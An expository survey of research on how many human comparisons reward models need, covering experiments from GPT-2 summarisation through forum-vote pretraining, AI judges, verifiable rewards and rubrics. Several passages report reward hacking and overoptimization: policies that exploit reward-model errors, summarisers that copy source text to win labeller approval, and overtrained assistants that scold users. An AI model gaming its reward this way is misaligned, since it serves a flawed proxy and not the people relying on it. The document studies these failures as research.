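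Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted curve on language models that can generalize. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest of these models, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward achieved. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, but a straight line explained only 57.1%.

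The result is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. All the test prompts were new, so the smaller models had not been trained on any comparisons of the responses they were choosing among. In the theorem, a policy gains nothing from such responses, but the gains here must have come from generalization. The experiment also used no human judges, and the researchers did not train a policy. They only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had produced.

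### Constants that nobody has measured

Turning these results into a labelling budget requires numbers that are not available for real systems. Zhu and colleagues leave the constant $C$ unspecified, and their coverage factor depends on what the best possible policy would do, which is unknown before training. Aouad and colleagues call $p$ a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts, and they do not estimate it for a language model. A developer can use the square-root rule to calculate that halving the error takes four times as many labels, but not to predict whether the first usable reward model will take 5,000 comparisons or five million.

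## Experiments with language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) provided the first counts of how many labels a language model needs. It applied reward modeling to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Unlike the Atari agents, GPT-2 had already learned a good deal about its subject from web pages before anyone judged its output, so the work was an early test of the agenda's hopeful conjecture that feedback only has to point a model to a concept it already has.

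### Five thousand labels for style

Workers hired through the labelling company Scale AI read a short excerpt from a book and four possible continuations. In one task they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other the most "vividly descriptive" one. Offering four continuations saves time because the worker reads the excerpt only once. A choice among four also provides up to two bits of information, compared with up to one bit for a choice between two.

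The reward model and the policy both started as copies of GPT-2. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy text and 86% of the time for descriptive text. Using 20,000 labels made no visible difference, as the 5,000-label policy won 48% of direct comparisons with the 20,000-label policy on one task and 47% on the other. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 labels. If each label took 30 seconds, 5,000 would have taken about 42 hours and cost around $420 at the $10 hourly wage in the agenda's footnote. The reward model scored two million continuations during training, or 400 for every human label.

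Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the count was low because GPT-2 probably already had some concept of a cheerful sentence. Earlier work had shown that a model trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues didn't train a reward model without pretraining, so the experiment fits the hopeful conjecture but doesn't show that pretraining was the cause.

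They also tried a free substitute for human labels. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then trained a policy to write text that the classifier scored as positive. People preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human labels to this one in 77% of cases. The human labels were more useful than the plentiful rated reviews because they were collected for the task itself, and a happy passage in a novel is not much like a favourable product review.

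### Sixty thousand labels for summaries

Summarisation was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels for each of two tasks, one using Reddit posts and the other using news articles. They measured the results with human votes and with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Measure | Reddit posts | News articles |
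|---|---:|---:|
| Average ROUGE with 15,000 labels | 10.1 | 29.6 |
| Average ROUGE with 30,000 labels | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Average ROUGE with 60,000 labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| People preferred the 60,000-label policy to the 15,000-label one | 79% | 47% |
| People preferred the 60,000-label policy to the 30,000-label one | 40% | 62% |

The researchers reported significant gains from more labels on both tasks, but their average scores support this only for Reddit. On news, the model trained on the fewest labels scored highest. The human votes show no clear pattern either. Results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive, so noise may explain much of the variation in the table.

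The main fault of the policies trained on 60,000 labels was copying, which more labels would not have fixed. The policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. They liked the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, even better than the policies' summaries.

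The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, and a labeller can check it quickly. The researchers checked 30 summaries per task from each model and found that 26 and 29 of the copying policies' summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. So the labellers had some reason for their choices, but they were not rewarding what the researchers meant by a good summary. When choosing one summary out of four, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with labellers only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They concluded that data quality was the limiting factor.

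Online feedback, one of the agenda's six remedies, made the quality problem worse. Labellers judged new summaries while the policy trained, so the reward model had often trained on a careless worker's answers by the time anyone noticed them. People still preferred the resulting policies about 65% of the time over policies trained with 60,000 labels of only the original model's output. For the style tasks, online feedback made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future labels in batches and retrain the policy between batches.

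### The same number of labels, better supervised

An overlapping group at OpenAI carried out that plan and superseded the 2019 summaries within a year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, about as many labels as before, but spent much more effort on the labellers. New labellers practised on a shared set of examples, and for some examples they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the worst performers.

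On one subset of the comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. These rates cannot be compared with the 2019 figures because each choice was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

The new policies wrote their own summaries instead of copying. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, they preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate reference summaries. The improvement can't be attributed to better labels alone, because the models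 were also larger than GPT-2 and the researchers had changed the training method.

The larger reward model also worked on summaries of news articles, although it had not been trained on any labels for them. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

Careless mistakes did less damage than a shared habit. Stiennon and colleagues tried removing the labels that workers had marked as less certain, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers, but neither change improved the reward model. A noisy label still contains some information, and independent errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The preference for copying in 2019 could not cancel out, because many labellers shared it.

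Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the labour, so the researchers usually had only one person judge each pair.

### What the next doubling buys

To see how much the number of comparisons mattered, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. Each doubling of the model raised it by about 1.8 points. For a fixed model, going from $n_0$ to $n$ comparisons therefore gives:

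$$\text{gain in accuracy} \approx 1.1 \times \log_2\frac{n}{n_0}\ \text{points}$$

Each doubling of the data adds the same 1.1 points but requires twice as many new labels as the one before. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons takes 8,000 new labels, while going from 64,000 to 128,000 takes 64,000, so each new label adds an eighth as much. If the trend continued, gaining five points over the result at 64,000 comparisons would take about 23 times as much data, or 1.5 million comparisons.

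Reward model accuracy could not keep rising indefinitely. If a labeller picks the better summary 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of individual labels. The largest gains in this experiment came from increasing model size. Doubling it had the same effect as collecting about three times as many labels, and developers were already building larger models for other reasons.

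The labelling took thousands of hours, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. Suppose the labelling took 3,000 hours at $10 an hour, and a GPU cost $2 an hour:

3,000 hours × $10 = $30,000

320 GPU-days × 24 hours × $2 = $15,360

These prices are assumptions, and the sum leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of pretraining. On these figures, halving the labels would have saved $15,000 and lowered accuracy by about a point, whereas halving them in the Atari experiments saved $18. OpenAI could afford the work, but the expense had already begun to limit the research. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know whether putting the same effort into writing good example summaries would have worked as well, but they could not afford to collect those summaries.

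In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's reward models on comparisons of open-ended conversations. The models' accuracy again rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and with the logarithm of model size.

### How labels affect overoptimization

An accurate reward model can still fail when a policy is optimized heavily against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the starting policy, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as their predicted scores kept rising. At the extreme, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgments.

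Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how overoptimization depends on the number of labels. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements of so many policies would have been very expensive. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and its score was treated as the true quality of any policy trained against them.

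They measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. When the system sampled several responses and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, true quality followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which true quality improves at first, and $\beta$ determines how fast errors in the reward model reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ while $\alpha$ stays the same would double the best attainable quality and quadruple the KL divergence the policy could reach before quality began to fall.

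With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, both more comparisons and larger reward models led to higher true quality and less overoptimization. Extra labels therefore make a reward model more accurate on ordinary pairs and also harder for a policy to exploit. The concern in the agenda was that this kind of robustness would be expensive.

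The threshold of 2,000 can't be assumed to hold for human feedback, because the judge was a neural network of the same family as the models trained on its judgments. Such models may copy its preferences more easily than a person's. The 2026 experiment by Aouad and colleagues, which found steeply diminishing returns to labels, also used a model as the judge.

### Fifteen million forum votes

The agenda described using existing data for unlabelled pretraining and paid annotation. Web forums made a third use possible, because their users had already judged millions of answers for their own reasons.

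Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained reward models on forum votes and reverted Wikipedia edits before fine-tuning them on human comparisons. This extra stage helped the models learn more from small sets of human comparisons. According to Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, however, the earlier team had only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested its models on the same kind of data.

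Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, repeated the idea at a much larger scale. They treated each forum post as a prompt, drew two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and counted the one with more net votes as better. They first compared three forums, using 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, a model trained on the question-and-answer site StackExchange scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, so most of what the models learned from votes did not depend on the topic.

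They then collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, more than 200 times as many as in the 2020 summarisation experiment, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The benefit depended on what the test measured.

- *Planted flaws.* Some tests pair a good response with one that contains a factual error or strays off the subject. Models of every size improved steadily with more votes.
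- *Known answers.* On mathematics, code and factual questions, the largest model improved on every test. The 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
- *Taste.* On tests where people or GPT-4 had simply chosen the response they liked better, more votes soon stopped helping at any size, and in places they did harm.

Length partly explains the failure on taste. Early in training, the model relied mostly on length. It picked the right reply in 82% of the pairs in which the longer reply had won, but in only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. With more training, it relied less on length and improved on the second group. The crowd and GPT-4 tended to favour long, heavily formatted responses, so a model that had stopped favouring them scored lower.

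Length and formatting only partly explain these results. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for both, the largest model generally moved ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, but more votes still brought no improvement. More votes also didn't help on a test labelled by trained annotators under strict guidelines, where the adjustment made little difference. The researchers left the reason as an open question. One plausible explanation is that StackExchange users vote mainly for answers that are correct and to the point, so their votes are of little use for predicting which of two acceptable answers someone else will prefer.

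The forum votes were more useful as preparation for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three sets of comparisons, with and without first training it on the forum votes. The table shows accuracy on a test of human preferences and on a test of mathematics answers.

| Comparisons used for fine-tuning | Human preferences, without → with forum stage | Mathematics, without → with forum stage |
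|---|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% |

With the forum stage, a model trained on 7,000 comparisons did better on both tests than one trained on 100,000 without it. At face value, 15 million pairs of votes replaced about 93,000 comparisons, or roughly 160 pairs per comparison. This was a good trade because the votes were free, though training on them took additional compute.

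The advantage may owe something to better labels, however, because trained people annotated HelpSteer2 while a language model labelled UltraFeedback. The benefit was also smaller when developers already had 800,000 comparisons. On several safety tests, the forum stage made the 72-billion-parameter model slightly worse, possibly because forum users rarely have to decide whether to refuse a question.

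### Learning to tell models apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that uses no votes at this stage. Its labels record which language model wrote each response, and they cost nothing to collect.

Suppose model A writes two responses to a prompt, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and model B writes one, $B_1$. The reward model reads $A_1$ as a reference and learns to give $A_2$ a higher score than $B_1$, because $A_2$ has the same author as the reference. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form:

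$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A_1,A_2)-r(A_1,B_1))}}$$

At this stage the reward model learns only how responses differ, not which differences people care about. It learns that in a second stage, where people rank three responses to the same prompt and the model learns to score the second-best as closer to the best than the worst is. During reinforcement learning, the policy earns a higher reward the more its response resembles a good reference response.

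Dou and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributed. They trained the same policy, InternLM3-8B, against reward models built in different ways and averaged its scores over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | With 1.8 billion parameters | With 7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (policy before this training) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and references | 59.5 | 60.8 |
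| Human rankings, references and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

With the same human rankings, pretraining improved the small reward model by about three points and the large one by about two and a half. The small model with pretraining also beat the large one without it. Because the researchers did not vary the number of rankings, the results don't show how many rankings pretraining could replace.

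Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR needs a good reference response for every training prompt. People or a stronger language model can write these responses, and both options cost money. The references alone did not produce the gain. When the policy only imitated them, its average stayed at 56.4.

The experiment also casts doubt on accuracy as a measure of whether a developer has enough feedback. Reward models without POLAR pretraining predicted human preferences about as well as those with it, but policies trained against them did clearly worse. The two POLAR models also had similar accuracy, but Llama 3.1 8B, a policy from Meta, averaged 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller. The reward models in each comparison would look almost identical on a curve like the one from 2020.

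Compared with what the agenda proposed, the most useful existing data was ordinary, unannotated text. Every reward model in these experiments, including POLAR's, started from a model already trained to predict text. Forum votes and authorship records then added a few points or made a small set of comparisons more effective. None of these experiments trained a reward model from scratch on the same comparisons, so they do not show how many labels the text pretraining made unnecessary.

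### Choosing which outputs to compare

Query selection had helped little in Atari games, but developers of language models had a new reason to try it. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that it would work well with labels collected in batches, because software could use each batch to choose the next questions. Several recent papers claim that query selection greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but in their experiments a program or a language model answered the questions instead of people.

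The biggest percentage comes from the simplest test. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players with similar records meet. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, looks for pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. If the current estimate gives the first item a probability $p$ of winning, the value of the comparison is approximately:

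$$p(1-p)$$

The variance of a comparison's outcome is 0.25 when the two items are evenly matched and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning. In simulation, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to recover the true scores of 100 items. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, which gives the claimed saving of 86%.

Each item was a number drawn from a bell curve rather than a piece of text, and a formula produced the answers. This is the extreme case from statistical theory, in which every item has its own unrelated score. A hundred items also form only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method compared each pair three or four times on average. A developer comparing responses to tens of thousands of prompts, by contrast, relies on the reward model to generalize. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to assemble training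 data for such a model, not as a replacement for one.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways of choosing which text responses to have people compare. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, samples two reward functions that are plausible given the feedback so far, then requests a comparison between the responses that each scores highest. It reached a given level of performance with far fewer comparisons than random selection. However, the feedback came from a reward model built on Gemini that simulated human answers.

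That method did not perform well in a broader comparison. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight language models answered each prompt. A set of small networks estimated the quality of every response and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked two responses, and a judge chose the better one. The networks were then retrained on the judge's choices before the next batch.

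The researchers used the finished datasets to train an ordinary reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a reward model. The table shows how much each selection rule raised the score above the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the software chose the pair | Fine-tuned policy | Reward model |
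|---|---:|---:|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than random choice for training reward models and worse for fine-tuning, much as in Atari. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both. It tends to select two strong responses, which makes sense for finding the best response but gives a model little contrast to learn from.

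The rule that worked best overall does nearly the opposite of Swiss InfoGain. It selects pairs in which one response could be far better than the other, even though the label is then easier to predict. With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned policies than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough. Reward models gained less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection.

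The last row of the table suggests why fine-tuning needed so few labels. Each pair in that row has one response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and the larger model's response is assumed to be better. With no judgements at all, that rule gave the highest average score for fine-tuning, mostly because of one benchmark, but the worst reward model in the table. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a policy can improve by moving toward a stronger model's writing even if the label adds no new information. A reward model has to learn what separates good responses from bad ones in general, and variety in the data appears to matter more for that.

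No people labelled the pairs here either. A large language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. People would probably find the wide-gap pairs easy to judge, so the method might suit them, but they make different mistakes from a model. The method also reduces only the number of judgements, since 30 models must answer each prompt before the software can choose two responses, which comes to 1.8 million responses for 60,000 prompts. Melikidze and colleagues list an interface for collecting human annotations among the extensions they would like to see.

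## Replacing human labels with AI labels and automatic checks

Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as their judge because it made large experiments practical and repeatable, and said they did not aim to fully replace human preferences. None of the six remedies in the 2018 agenda had a language model judge in place of a person. The agenda's recursive scheme gave people AI assistants, but a person still made each judgement. With AI feedback, a language model makes the judgement, so the cost of a label depends on the price of computing instead of on wages and reading time.

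### Training on written principles

Anthropic ran the first large test of the idea. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chat assistant to refuse harmful requests without using any human labels for harm. They started with a model that human feedback had already made helpful, and which therefore often helped with harmful requests too. Constitutional training then has five steps:

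1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. Software draws one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in light of that principle, then to rewrite it. This happens four times per prompt.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
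4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, the judge, reads both answers and a randomly drawn principle, and picks the less harmful answer.
5. A reward model trains on the judge's comparisons together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and the policy trains against that reward model.

One principle is that the judge should pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This resembles the agenda's proposed remedy of using natural language.

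The judge assigns a probability to each of two answers. If it gives answer A 0.30 and answer B 0.10, the software rescales these to 0.75 and 0.25 and uses them as $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ in the cross-entropy loss. The reward gap that best fits this label is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and it shrinks as the two probabilities get closer. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the best-fitting gap to 0.41.

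The reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. They also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the finished models. Bai and colleagues expected that a model could also learn helpfulness without human labels, but left that for later work.

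Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. Some of that advantage probably came from better instructions rather than a better judge. Anthropic had collected the human labels earlier, under instructions that probably favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, it told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objection. With AI labels, a developer can fix this kind of mistake by rewriting a principle and running the judge again, instead of paying people for new labels under new instructions.

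Constitutional training did not prevent overoptimization. Models trained for too long scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. The model's critiques were often inaccurate, though its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. For the larger models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite worked about as well.

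### AI and human labels for the same pairs

A fairer comparison would have humans and AI label the same pairs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using three existing sets of human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, of helpful and harmless replies. They had a large version of the company's PaLM 2 model relabel the pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each, and had people judge the results.

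| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model accuracy on human choices: summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model accuracy on human choices: helpful replies | 67.8% | 76.0% |
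| Reward model accuracy on human choices: harmless replies | 69.7% | 72.1% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-label policy to the human-label policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, neither significantly different from a tie. The AI-label reward models predicted human choices less accurately on all three tasks, yet the policies trained with them did as well or better. As with POLAR, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its usefulness in training.

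Lee and colleagues also estimated the price of labelling one pair of summaries. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They used GPT-4's prices at the time and counted each pair twice, because the judge had to see the summaries in both orders. For people, they used the list price of Google's labelling service:

AI: 2 × (830 tokens read × $0.00003 + 61 tokens written × $0.00006) = $0.057

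H: 304 words × $0.11 per 50 words = $0.67

At these prices, labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,000 with AI and $62,000 with people. These estimates exclude the cost of training the labellers and setting up the AI judge.

In a more recent experiment, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid 8.3 cents for each human label and about 0.1 cents for each label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. AI labels were roughly 80 times cheaper than human labels in this experiment, compared with more than ten times cheaper in the 2023 one. However, the 2026 labellers decided whether single TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, which takes much less reading than comparing two summaries of a post, so the two experiments do not show how far the price of the same label has fallen.

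Lee and colleagues still used human labels to choose the prompts for their AI judge. For each task, they tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the answers closest to the human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples. With the best prompt for summaries, the judge's answers matched the human labels 78% of the time. People agreed with each other 73–77% of the time in the original summarisation work, but Lee and colleagues had kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which were probably easier than average.

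The best prompt for the AI labeler produced labels that agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a simpler prompt. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with the best prompt's labels over the other policy's 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues cautioned that they had compared only one pair of policies.

All three tasks involved short texts that an ordinary reader can assess, so the experiment does not show whether an AI judge can replace a doctor reading a treatment plan or an engineer reviewing a long program. Lee and colleagues advised treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased policy could do serious harm.

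### Larger datasets with fewer human labels

Cheap AI labels let researchers outside the big laboratories build large preference datasets. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* from 63,967 instructions in public datasets. Four models, drawn from a pool of 17, responded to each instruction. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant. The scores yielded 340,025 comparisons without human labelling.

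A reward model trained only on these comparisons predicted the human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding public datasets, most of them labelled by people, raised the average to 71.0%. Accuracy rose by four to seven points on the three tests whose own training data the researchers had added, but by only 0.1 points on the fourth. Human labels therefore seem to have helped mainly by teaching the model what particular groups of labellers prefer.

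The Chinese company Skywork AI used far more data and had people do part of the work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and selected 26 million for training. Many of the original labels came from language models and were unreliable. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting reward model.

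In the first of two stages of checking, people carefully labelled a set of pairs. They used a search engine to check facts and had a language model run code to test it. They could ask language models for advice but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of language models then labelled many more pairs, with each prompt including similar pairs that people had already labelled. The researchers trained the reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.

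The software then looked for more pairs like those the reward model found difficult. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability of $p$, the number of similar pairs to fetch was:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A mistake therefore added eight new pairs, a correct answer with $p = 0.6$ four, and a correct answer with $p = 0.9$ one. This is a form of query selection, but it uses known human answers as well as the reward model's uncertainty. After eight rounds, the first stage had accumulated about a million pairs.

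In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement. The first stage covered less than 4% of the final 26 million pairs, and people labelled only some of those. The best reward model trained on the full set has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven tests. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

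To measure what the human labels contributed, Liu and colleagues repeated the first round with parts of the method removed. When only language models checked the new pairs, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance, compared with 2.3 points when people checked them. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI checking without them. The researchers noted that their AI judges may have been too weak.

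A further experiment varied the help that people received when labeling. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when people also had written notes on what a good response to the request should contain, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. Without this help, a person's label apparently adds little more than a language model's. The more useful labels took more effort, so part of the money saved by collecting fewer labels pays for the extra time spent on each one.

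### Checks that need no judge

For some tasks, a program can score outputs without human comparisons. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, the program can give a reward of 1 when the model's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. For code, it can run unit tests, which check the code's output on chosen inputs. These verifiable rewards require human work once per problem instead of once per output. If a policy goes through 10,000 problems five times and makes 16 attempts at each problem every time, it produces 800,000 outputs, which would cost $536,000 to label at $0.67 each. The automatic check needs only the 10,000 answers, many of which people have already written for exams and textbooks.

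The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this method with DeepSeek-R1 (2025). It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with two automatic rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting its reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for this training, partly because a policy can exploit such a model's errors. But for the finished R1, it used reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests, which had no answer to check.

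Liu and colleagues likewise argue that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. Their tests also suggest that a model trained heavily on problems with checkable answers becomes better at judging some subjects than others. When asked to pick the better of two responses, DeepSeek-R1 was right 92.9% of the time on coding and 80.4% on mathematics, but only 59.1% on knowledge questions, where guessing would score 50%. The best standard version of the Skywork reward model, which learned from comparisons, scored 76.6% on knowledge and 78.6% on coding.

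An automatic check covers only what its author thought to test. A program can pass every unit test and still be insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain. People therefore have to write good tests and inspect a sample of the outputs that pass.

### Rubrics

A medical explanation or a business plan has no single correct answer, but people can often list what a good one should contain. A rubric turns such a list into a reward. A judge model decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the software computes a weighted average:

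$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for telling the reader to seek urgent care, three for asking about current medication and two for plain language. A response that meets the first and third criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. People or models write the rubric once, and the judge can apply it to any number of responses.

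Lee and colleagues tested a very simple version of this, with one short instruction in place of a list. During training, a small PaLM 2 model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on these scores to the starting model's 74% of the time, and to those from a policy trained with a separate reward model 60% of the time. That reward model had learned from the same small judge's comparisons. Direct scoring needs no separate reward model that could go out of date as the policy changes, but the judge has to score every response during training.

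More detailed criteria can improve the labels. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's four separate scores instead of a single overall score, its average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.0%. On the test with no matching training data, it rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. The criteria may not explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 assessed the four responses together for the separate scores but one at a time for the overall score.

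Hakimi and colleagues tested a rubric that asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of about 26,000 comments as hostile with these two questions, compared with 30.2% with a single general question. People had found 21.7% hostile in a smaller sample, but that sample deliberately included extra comments that the single-question version had flagged. The true rate in the full set was therefore probably lower, and the close match is partly luck.

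The questions also helped people agree. In a pilot with one general question, the agreement score between human labellers was only 0.175, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With the two questions it was between 0.43 and 0.49, though on a slightly different measure. Whether human or AI, the judge no longer had to decide alone what "hostile" should mean. The people who choose the rubric's criteria make that decision instead, and if they leave out something important, every label will leave it out too.

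### The same mistake a million times

The main objection to AI judges is that their mistakes are correlated. Careless errors by different people partly cancel out, but a single model applies the same bias to every pair of responses, and a policy trained on its labels can learn to exploit that bias. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't reduce the bias and only helps the reward model learn it more precisely.

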